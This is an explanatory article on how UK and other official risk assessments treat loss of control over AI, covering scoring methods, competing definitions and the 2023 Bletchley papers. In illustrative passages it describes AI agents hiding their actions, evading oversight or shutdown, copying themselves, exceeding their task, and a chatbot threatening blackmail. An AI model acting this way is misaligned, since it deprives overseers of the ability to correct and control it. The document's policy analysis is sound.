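# Loss of control over AI in official government risk assessments

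## How a scenario gets into a government risk assessment

Loss of control over AI means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Since 2023, several governments have described this possibility in official papers. Governments also keep lists that rate the emergencies a country should prepare for, such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks, but most of the published lists leave out loss of control. This is partly because of what officials believe about AI, and partly because the rules for getting onto such a list suit some dangers much better than others.

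The UK is a good example because its government publishes its method. The central document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas, and the National Risk Register (NRR) is its public version. The NRR was first published in 2008, and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the structure and content of the classified original. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Other countries use similar methods. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, for instance, assessors also rate scenarios for impact and likelihood.

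### Owners and worst cases

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, assigns each risk in the NSRA to a "lead government department", usually the one that already makes policy in that area. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK government, 2023) lists the Treasury as the lead for disruption to financial services, the energy department for electricity failures in Great Britain, and the environment department, Defra, for loss of water supply in England.

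A lead department has to look out for new risks in its area, assess them, try to prevent them, write and rehearse plans, run the central response and manage the recovery. A new scenario therefore needs a department that considers it part of its remit. None of the first 44 types of emergency on the 2023 list, which run from infectious disease to the disruption of emergency services, is a failure of AI. When an emergency has no obvious owner, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on who should lead, and coordinates in the meantime. But this applies only once a crisis is under way, and does not put anything on the register beforehand.

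Officials find candidate risks by consulting people across the UK and devolved governments, scientists, independent experts and practitioners, as the UK government (2026) explains in its progress report on the Resilience Action Plan, its national strategy for emergencies. The department responsible for a risk then turns it into a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk once officials have set aside highly unlikely extremes. The scenario scored in the register is therefore not a forecast. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. In the river-flooding scenario, a large urban area is flooded for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

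This rule filters risks before anyone scores them. If a department judges a version of a risk too far-fetched, it drops that version at the drafting stage, without giving it even a very low likelihood score. Planners then prepare for the versions that remain. The UK's pandemic planning shows how this can go wrong. Before 2020, its scenario assumed an illness like influenza, because planners reasoned that a flu plan would work for most respiratory diseases. Officials have since widened the scenario to cover all five routes of transmission.

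The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk. It also recommended that the UK government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government has kept lead departments, but the Cabinet Office now also has a leadership role for the most serious risks. A review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) method is considering several scenarios per risk, and the government plans to introduce the resulting changes from 2027.

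### Likelihood, impact and the time limit

The department scores its scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The two scores are independent, so a scenario can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The likelihood bands below are the current ones. The casualty and cost figures come from the 2023 edition, in which the UK government published some of its impact thresholds.

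| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Fatalities | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

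(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.)

The percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents, natural hazards and other non-malicious risks. It is two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because hostile intentions and methods change faster. At a constant rate, a 5% chance over two years is about a 12% chance over five, so an attack and an accident in the same column are not equally frequent. Because of the time limit, a disaster that officials expect no sooner than ten years from now will score near the bottom for likelihood, however bad it would be.

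Departments base the percentage for storms and accidents on data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they combine the adversary's intent, the adversary's capability and the target's vulnerability into one figure.

The likelihood labels can mislead. A 5–25% chance scores 4 out of 5 on the risk matrix, and the 2026 guide labels it "High", but the same chance is "highly unlikely" on the standard scale UK intelligence analysts use to tie words to percentages, as reproduced in the 2023 register. The matrix's top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

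Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In 2023 departments scored each dimension from 0 to 5 and combined the results into a single number. In the UK government's 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall score. Under both methods, each step up the scale means roughly five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. The scale stops at 5, so the matrix cannot show that one danger is far worse than another once both have passed the last threshold. A disaster that kills 1,500 people gets the same score as one that kills a million.

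Each score has a confidence rating. Assessors consider the quality of the evidence, the assumptions they had to make and the outside events that might change the assessment. The 2023 register shows the resulting uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted point. The method therefore allows for weak evidence, at least in principle.

Eight standing panels of outside academic, technical and scientific specialists, each with an independent chair, then review the submission, according to the Resilience Action Plan (UK government, 2025). They correct it, point out what is uncertain and catch inconsistent scoring between departments. The Cabinet Office used to run the exercise as one large assessment, and the round that ended in autumn 2022 involved some 25,000 pieces of data. It now updates the NSRA several times a year, and departments reassess a risk when new evidence turns up.

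### How water failure became a top risk

Failure of the water supply is an example of how the process works for an ordinary hazard. Defra owns this risk for England. The cause is an accident or a breakdown, so the five-year period applies. A cyber attack on water infrastructure is a separate entry, added in 2026, with a two-year period and a different method for estimating likelihood. In the 2023 matrix, water supply failure was in the bottom row, with an impact of 1.

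The 2026 edition gives water failure an impact score of 5. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much more serious effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. Schools, hospitals and care homes struggle without water. If an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasts for weeks or months, tankers and bottled water may not be enough, and the authorities may have to consider evacuating people. With a likelihood of 5–25%, water failure is now in the same cell of the risk matrix as a pandemic. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary from a business continuity organisation, describes these two as the most severe risks in the register.

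The government does not cite a water disaster as the reason for the new score. Other 2026 changes did follow events. Officials added an entry on "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and they revised the entry on national power failure, which they rate as unlikely but catastrophic, after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. So scenarios often enter the register or move up it after a disaster somewhere, but analysis alone can also be enough.

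Once a risk is in the NSRA, the UK government undertakes to plan for it through the lead department. Officials also test 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the worst-case scenarios. The government's March 2026 response to the Covid-19 Inquiry's second report refers to a "Concept of Operations" for each risk rated catastrophic, a document that sets out in advance which crisis structures will start up and how they will make decisions.

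### Acute and chronic risks

All of this applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. Climate change, for example, is a chronic risk that makes wildfires, an acute risk, more likely. Until 2022 the NSRA covered both kinds. Officials then removed chronic risks to make the assessment more useful to emergency planners, and serious and organised crime, among others, came off the register as a result.

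In July 2025, the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them, including the effects of AI. It has no matrix and requires no estimates of likelihood, because the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science judged that such estimates work less well for systemic, lasting problems. They instead combined a review of evidence with workshops on possible futures, then mapped how the risks contribute to one another. The mitigations in the analysis are examples, and the government warns that they may not be current policy.

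The sorting is not final, because one subject can have both an acute and a chronic side. At every update of the NSRA and the register, the owners of acute risks must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. AI can therefore affect the score of a cyber attack, for example, without having its own entry.

### What inclusion commits a government to

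When a minister or journalist reports that a government "recognises" a danger, how much that means depends on the kind of document the claim is based on. Five kinds come up repeatedly in discussions of AI.

| Kind of document | UK example | What inclusion commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Scored register | NSRA and NRR | A named owner, a likelihood and impact score, and a plan |
| Chronic-risk analysis | Chronic Risks Analysis | Acknowledging a long-term problem; no score and no emergency plan |
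| Department's internal register | AI risk register of the science and technology department | Attention within that department; no duty on others |
| Security threat assessment | Nature Security Assessment | An official judgement that a danger is credible; action needs a further decision |
| Commissioned or discussion paper | Research reports on AI | Nothing beyond having published it |

Departments and agencies can run their own risk registers, with or without the national method. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) follows that method closely, using worst-case scenarios, a five-year period and scores from 1 to 5. It is public, so outsiders can check it. The AI register belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and outsiders know about it only from ministers. DSIT also includes the AI Security Institute (AISI),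 called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, which tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An authoritative security assessment can leave open what the government should do next. The Nature Security Assessment, on the collapse of ecosystems as a threat to the UK, drew on scientific evidence, structured expert judgement and national security analysis. After publishing it, the government commissioned three years of research into indicators and early warning. This research is a real result of the assessment, but it is well short of a tested emergency plan.

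Commissioned research is weaker evidence of a government's own view. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) paid a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, to write an up-to-date account of AI in consumer products and published it as "an independent research report". A warning in such a paper shows that officials have seen the argument, but not that they accept it.

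### What the public register may leave out

The classified NSRA may contain more than the NRR. The UK government's policy since 2023 has been "transparent by default", and it says it withholds information only in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial confidentiality. But its 2026 guide acknowledges that some highly sensitive areas are missing from the register or not listed individually. In 2023 officials grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score, so readers could not work out the score of any one attack. The public list of lead departments also omits a few types of risk. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* names end-to-end encryption as a chronic risk but does not assess it, on the grounds that the analysis is under review.

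The public register is also updated less often than the classified NSRA. Officials revise the NSRA several times a year, but the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the first public edition after the 2023 register, came out on 16 January 2025, and the next followed eighteen months later. Because AI develops quickly, officials can add a good deal to the classified version between public editions.

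By default, the UK government publishes the risks in its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) in the National Risk Register. A scenario's absence from the register is therefore decent evidence that the NSRA lacks it too, unless there is a particular reason for secrecy. It is weaker evidence that officials dismiss the danger. The government wrote in 2023 that the assessment does not try to capture every risk. It aims for a representative set, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power. Officials can therefore take a danger seriously but leave it out because they think the plans for other risks already cover the damage it would do.

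## What governments mean by loss of control and misalignment

Officials define loss of control differently, and the definition they use partly determines whether a risk register leaves it out. Some definitions require only that people cannot reliably stop an AI system when they want to, while others also require that control be almost impossible to regain. UK security officials have mostly described an AI system that escapes the people supervising it.

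### The official wordings

After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it, but its independent writers decide its content, which does not necessarily represent any government's view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This excludes a system that its operators bring back under control within a few hours.

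Loss of control is active when an AI system undermines human oversight, for instance by concealing its actions or disabling a monitor. It is passive when people stop overseeing the system properly. The House of Lords Library, the research service of the UK's upper house, summarises several reasons that the report's 2025 edition gives for passive loss. AI decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check. People may also trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control covers only active loss, while a section on human autonomy covers some similar passive scenarios.

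The European Union uses the term in regulation. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and one way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies signing the code must consider, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be permanent, and because the definition uses "or", losing any one of the three abilities may be enough.

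UK officials have used shorter phrases. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A year later, the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". Both phrases suggest active loss, because "evade" implies that the system escapes oversight, not that people have stopped checking it.

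The Cabinet Office phrase also mentions only oversight, which is different from control. Read literally, it covers a case where engineers could switch a system off at any moment but do not know it is doing anything wrong, and leaves out a case where they can watch every step the system takes but cannot stop it. The phrase comes from a press release rather than a legal text, so its drafters may not have intended the distinction.

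| Source | What people lose | Must control be very hard to regain? | Does it cover passive loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's control over the system | Yes | No, treated elsewhere |
| European Commission | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | Arguably |
| MI5 | Oversight and control | Not stated | Apparently not |
| Cabinet Office | Oversight | Not stated | Apparently not |

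*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions like these and found no consensus. Some authors think only an AI more intelligent than humans could cause loss of control, while others think a "sufficiently capable" machine could. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has one of the broadest definitions, which covers any system that pursues goals its operators did not intend or works beyond the scope they set. In a study commissioned by the UK government, the research organisation RAND uses a narrower definition, which requires that human oversight fail to constrain a general-purpose AI and that the results be unintended and potentially catastrophic.

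### How misalignment can lead to active loss

Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. It is the most commonly discussed cause of active loss of control. It can arise unintentionally because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn in training.

A model can become misaligned when its developers reward the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misspecification. Developers cannot directly measure whether an answer is helpful or true, so they train the model on a stand-in, such as whether human evaluators approve of its answers. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, this kind of feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

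A model trained on a reasonable goal can also learn a different one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach that location instead of the coin, and both behaviours earned the same score during training.

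An agent that walks past a coin is harmless, but the same kind of error could lead to loss of control. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent might start deleting backups. If the staff notice, they will stop it and the bill will go back up, so hiding the deletions and preventing the staff from changing its instructions both help the agent reach its goal. The agent does not need to be conscious or hostile to do this, only good at finding actions that lead to its goal when human correction would prevent it from getting there.

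A wrong goal alone is not enough for active loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues say requires three conditions: the AI system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, a customer service chatbot cannot create new computing resources for itself, but an agent with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to.

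Misalignment and loss of control can therefore each occur without the other. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". No one had intended it to produce such messages, so it was misaligned, but its developer could still change it or switch it off. Conversely, someone could deliberately build a system to resist control, and that system would be doing what its builder intended. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary malfunction could also cause loss of control if the system had enough access and authority, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger entirely.

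### Misuse, malfunction, over-reliance and extinction

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what they want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks by whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful, and whether the source is a human or an AI. When a terrorist designs a weapon with a chatbot's help, the terrorist intends the harm, the AI succeeds at something dangerous, and the terrorist stays in control throughout. Misuse and loss of control overlap when someone builds or instructs an AI system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues mention malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems as possible motives.

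Ordinary malfunctions are much more common than loss of control. When a model invents a legal citation, for example, people can still correct the model. The International AI Safety Report places loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", next to a separate section on reliability. Unlike reliability failures, its loss-of-control scenarios involve an AI system that has much greater capabilities and uses them to undermine oversight. The European Commission also lists misalignment and unreliable performance as separate sources of risk.

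Over-reliance is harder to separate because it can turn into passive loss of control. People who work with automated systems tend to accept their output and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. They can also lose skills. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. Those clinicians relied on the AI too much, but they could still overrule it. Over-reliance becomes passive loss of control when people can no longer check the AI's decisions or take them back. This change may have no clear starting point, and Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

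Human extinction is one possible outcome of loss of control, which some experts take seriously and others consider implausible. None of the official wordings above requires it. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from earlier writing by how severe the harm was and how difficult it was to stop. They reserve "strict" loss of control for the most severe scenarios that are also the hardest to stop, such as human extinction. "Bounded" loss of control covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. This middle category fits a risk register best. Officials who equate loss of control with extinction may drop it at the drafting stage because they think it too unlikely. Yet a bounded event that killed just over 1,000 people would reach the top of the UK's impact scale.

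### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank's automated trading system loses billions of pounds in ten minutes, before anyone can halt it. The MI5 and Cabinet Office phrases do not cover this case, because the system has not evaded its supervisors. It also does not meet Bengio and colleagues' test, because the bank regains control quickly and a specialised trading program is not general-purpose AI. If the system ran on one of the advanced models covered by the EU code, the EU wording would arguably apply, because staff could not reliably shut it down when it mattered. The 2025 report also lists decisions too fast for human oversight as a route to passive loss of control. The incident could reasonably be called a brief passive loss of control in the everyday sense, though a UK planner would probably treat it as disruption to financial services, for which the Treasury is already responsible.

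Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, and the agent breaks into another company's server to do so. The engineer notices an hour later and shuts it down. This is a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because the agent went beyond its task. It may also be one under the Cabinet Office phrase, because the agent escaped oversight for an hour. Under the EU wording, the answer depends on whether one lapse shows that people could not "reliably direct" the model. Bengio and colleagues would exclude it, and Stix and colleagues would call it a "deviation", their term for a harmful event that is relatively easy to contain. It is probably best described as a near miss, since the agent was misaligned but the shutdown worked.

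A system that a hostile state builds to resist shutdown is harder to classify, because it matters who has lost control. If the state can still stop the system, it is a weapon under the state's control, and its victims are facing a cyber attack. If the state cannot stop it either, it is outside "anyone's control", and the 2025 report explicitly allowed for active loss of control through deliberate design. The MI5 and Cabinet Office phrases do not resolve this, since they do not specify whose oversight the AI system evades. The EU code is of little practical help, because it relies on commitments by companies, and a hostile state's weapons programme is unlikely to make them.

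The fourth case is a ministry that pays benefits through an AI system and has let go of the staff who used to do the work. Officials can switch the system off, but then millions of people would not be paid. Under the EU wording they have arguably kept control, since they can still shut the model down and it has not evaded anyone. But going back would be very costly, which is half of the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. If officials no longer understand the system's decisions or can no longer change them, the ministry has lost control passively, even though the off switch works. Otherwise, it depends on AI in the way it depends on electricity. In the UK's scheme, a slow change like this would be a chronic risk, and a halt in payments would be an acute one.

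### Why a planner needs a definition

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) how it defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied on 5 March in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts take the possibility seriously. Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, but gave no definition and did not say whether departments share one. RAND had recommended in July 2025 that governments agree on a clear, shared definition and set criteria for detecting a loss of control event. The Cabinet Office's phrase of October 2026 is at least a public description, but it does not settle most of the hard cases.

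The UK method scores each scenario for likelihood and impact, so two departments that agree about AI could give opposite scores if they define loss of control differently. If the term includes any agent that exceeds its task for an hour, the chance of at least one case in five years is close to 100%, and the impact may be trivial. If it means that nobody can ever regain control, a department might put the likelihood below 0.2% and the impact at the maximum.

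The definition also affects which department owns the risk and the period over which it is assessed. An accidental escape would be a non-malicious risk, assessed over five years, and DSIT might own it. A hostile state's self-sustaining system would be a malicious risk, assessed over two years, and a department concerned with security might own it. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" also has other meanings in other fields. In car safety it can refer to a vehicle turning off its intended path, and in cybersecurity to unauthorised access to personal data.

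A risk register is made of scenarios, so officials can leave some questions of definition to academics. A department could write a useful scenario about an agent spreading through cloud services without deciding whether a ministry's dependence on AI also counts as loss of control. But it would still have to decide whose control has failed, over which system, and how long it takes to get control back, because the response depends on all of these.

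Staff also need to recognise an event while it is happening. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition, officials may raise false alarms over minor failures and miss early signs of serious ones. The UK government is now considering how to identify and report near misses involving AI, as part of wider work to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. If a hospital's scheduling agent ignored one instruction and then obeyed the next, the hospital would have to know whether to report the incident.

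## What the UK government's 2023 papers said

In October 2023, a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI. Two discuss loss of control, but the third, which draws on intelligence assessments, does not. None of the papers gives the government's own estimate of how likely loss of control is. Journalists picked up the statement that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. This statement is weaker than it sounds, and officials immediately added that many experts consider such a threat highly unlikely.

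The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) had already named misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk the summit would focus on. The government published the papers on 25 and 26 October to prepare for the summit. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, presented them as one report in three parts. In it, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the UK "the first country in the world to formally summarise the risks". But officials labelled the main paper and one of its annexes as not being government policy.

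### The discussion paper's two conditions

DSIT produced the UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts many claims about AI catastrophe. DSIT noted that the paper did not represent the reviewers' views, because they had only offered comments.

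DSIT sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and described two ways of losing control that match the passive and active kinds. In the passive case, it said, restoring human control costs more as the economy becomes more dependent on AI. DSIT compared this with climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening. It also said that organisations were already deploying "misaligned" systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content.

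DSIT set two conditions for the active case, similar to two of the three in the later International AI Safety Report. An AI system must be disposed, by design or by accident, to reduce human control, and it must be capable of doing so despite countermeasures. A system that tries to copy itself to another server and gets caught would meet the first condition but not the second.

The evidence for each condition was limited in 2023. As evidence of disposition, DSIT cited laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals. On capability, it described early signs that AI systems could manipulate people, exploit weaknesses in software, and copy and adapt themselves without help. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with that side considerably more often. DSIT concluded that such abilities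 were not yet enough to pose significant risks. It added that to cause a catastrophe, AI systems would also need some control over systems such as military or financial ones, which they could gain themselves or be given by people.

DSIT reported that "many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely and that "many experts" thought permanent, catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. It did not say which group was larger or had the better argument. It called the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood". A research department can reasonably stop there, but a department filling in a risk register has to give a likelihood.

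### Annex A and three pathways to catastrophe

The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff did desk research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The acknowledgements list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, and officials from the Cabinet Office and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The paper includes five scenarios for AI in 2030, which the office offered as planning aids, not predictions.

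The office listed loss of human control among eight categories of future risk, with over-reliance as a separate category. It then set out three pathways that other writers had proposed for how AI could cause a catastrophe:

- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off.
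- **Single point of failure.** One company pulls so far ahead of its competitors that its model controls, or underlies, several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People give AI more and more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they do not fully understand and cannot contain its failures.

Only misalignment requires an AI system that resists people. Overreliance is passive loss of control. The single point of failure could result from ordinary unreliability or misuse if enough essential services ran on the same model, so an emergency planner might treat it as a problem of market concentration or infrastructure.

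The office also named five capabilities that could make an existential catastrophe more likely: acting autonomously, evading shutdown or oversight, cooperating with other capable AI systems, recognising when it is being tested, and improving itself. The experts agreed to some extent that these were the riskiest characteristics, but disagreed about when they might appear and whether they could emerge without anyone designing them. The office warned that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

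### The intelligence-based paper

The third paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, draws on intelligence assessments, research and expert advice. It excludes military uses and covers only about 18 months. Officials expected generative AI mostly to amplify existing dangers such as cyber attacks, fraud and disinformation.

Annex B does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning of unanticipated risks, including some "that result from lack of predictability of AI systems". It gives no reason for the omission, but its scope largely explains it. Annex B defines a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent", and most of the analysis is about what criminals, terrorists and other hostile groups might do with the technology. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes does not fit easily into that framework,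 and few people in 2023 expected one to cause a disaster by 2025. The omission is therefore weak evidence of what the intelligence agencies thought about the longer term.

The press release described the whole set of papers as drawing on intelligence assessments, and The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* applied that description to the sentence about an existential threat. But that sentence comes from the Government Office for Science, not the intelligence agencies, and the Office gave its sources as expert engagement and desk research.

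### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

In its summary, the UK government's Annex A says that, given the uncertainty, there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat (human extinction or the collapse of society) if it is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It adds that many experts see this as "highly unlikely". For it to happen, AI systems would have to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

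The statement that the threat cannot be ruled out means that the evidence does not show it to be impossible. That would be true whether the real chance was one in a million or one in three. The statement also covers only what AI could do if people failed to align or control it, and the office did not estimate how likely that failure is.

The office reported that many experts saw "few plausible routes" to the existential threat, which is not quite the same as none. It called its 2030 scenarios "plausible", but not the threat itself. Doing so would have gone further, because it would have meant that officials could see a believable way for the threat to happen. "Likely" would have been a much stronger claim, since it means a 55–75% chance on the intelligence community's probability scale, which the office printed at the end of the paper.

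On the same scale, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, so a literal reading is that many experts put the chance of extinction or social collapse in that range. The office probably did not mean this, because the phrase describes the views of outside experts, and the body of the paper instead uses "very low likelihood", which is not on the scale. But an official who applied the scale literally would score the risk 4 out of 5 on the national risk matrix, while one who took the words in their everyday sense would probably choose 1. The office also did not say what period the chance covered, and a risk register has to include that.

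The office explained what evidence was missing, which makes its statement more informative than a general claim that the risk cannot be ruled out. There were no agreed tests for the most dangerous characteristics, and experts disagreed on whether anyone could build reliable shutdown mechanisms for future systems. These gaps weaken confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of disaster, though research could narrow them. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who contributed to the paper, made a similar point about forecasting in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), where he called extrapolation "a very inexact process".

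The threat looks remote because an AI system would have to do everything on the list. The version in the body of the paper is slightly less demanding. There, the office wrote that a model must "be given or gain" some control over important systems, which means people might hand over that control themselves.

The sentence's main limitation for a risk register is that it covers only the most extreme outcome. An official could cite Annex A to justify leaving extinction out of a worst-case scenario, but not to justify leaving out an AI agent that disables hospital systems for a week.

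### Headlines, the speech and the declaration

On 26 October the press drew either alarm or reassurance from the same material. The Journal put the "rule out" sentence in its headline and gave the experts' doubts in the text. A live blog reposted as RNA News' *Rishi Sunak issues warning over AI ahead of UK summit* described the government as "admitting" that it could not rule out an existential threat, wording that suggested a reluctant concession. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with the message that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over.

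Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely", and quoted a statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then said that this was not something to lose sleep over "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. Heale (2023), in the *Spectator* article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for Sunak.

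Prime Minister Sunak himself called the risk unlikely, whereas the Government Office for Science had attributed the low estimate to experts. He also tied the risk to "super intelligence", although the office had argued that it depends on a model's particular capabilities and how people use it, whether or not the model matches humans in every area. He argued that the possible consequences were serious enough for leaders to act even if the risk was small. He announced the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, and said that the UK would not rush to regulate.

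A week later, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An "issue of control" can be much milder than a loss of control, such as a chatbot ignoring part of an instruction. The signatories did not mention extinction, and they expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. A commentator on the forum LessWrong, who thought the summit a success overall, complained in the post *On the UK Summit* that the declaration "neglected existential risk".

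In one respect, though, the declaration is stronger than Annex A, because the governments made its claims themselves instead of attributing them to experts. They jointly affirmed a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. Neither the discussion paper nor Annex A is a joint position of governments. The declaration gives no probability, however, and does not oblige any government to add AI to a national register.

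The Singaporean minister Josephine Teo chaired the summit's session on loss of control. The session summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), repeats the "rule out" sentence almost word for word but leaves out that many experts thought the threat highly unlikely. It says instead that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. It also raises the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, some aspects of frontier AI development. The UK published the summary as chair of the summit and, again, not as government policy.

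### What the chief scientific adviser told the Lords

On 28 November 2023, Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She described the main discussion paper as "a sort of call to arms" and her own office's annex as "honest brokerage", which set out what people on each side believed (*Large language models*, transcript, 2023). This supports the narrow reading of the "rule out" sentence, because her office was reporting a disagreement and had not tried to settle it.

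Baroness Fraser asked whether the UK had credible warning indicators for AI, as it does for pandemics. McLean answered that it could not yet have them for the catastrophic risks, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between the present and the catastrophe. A case of swine flu had been found the day before, and she said she could describe in very specific detail what would have to happen for it to become a pandemic. She could not do the same for AI. The three pathways in Annex A are outlines, so planners cannot use them to decide what to measure or when to raise the alarm. McLean expected the new AI Safety Institute to produce better descriptions.

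McLean also told the committee that opinion varied so much partly because "there is not that much evidence". She said the disagreement was not between companies and universities, and that new evidence would resolve some of it. The 2023 position is therefore provisional. She did not estimate the probability of the danger or argue that it was too speculative for government to study.

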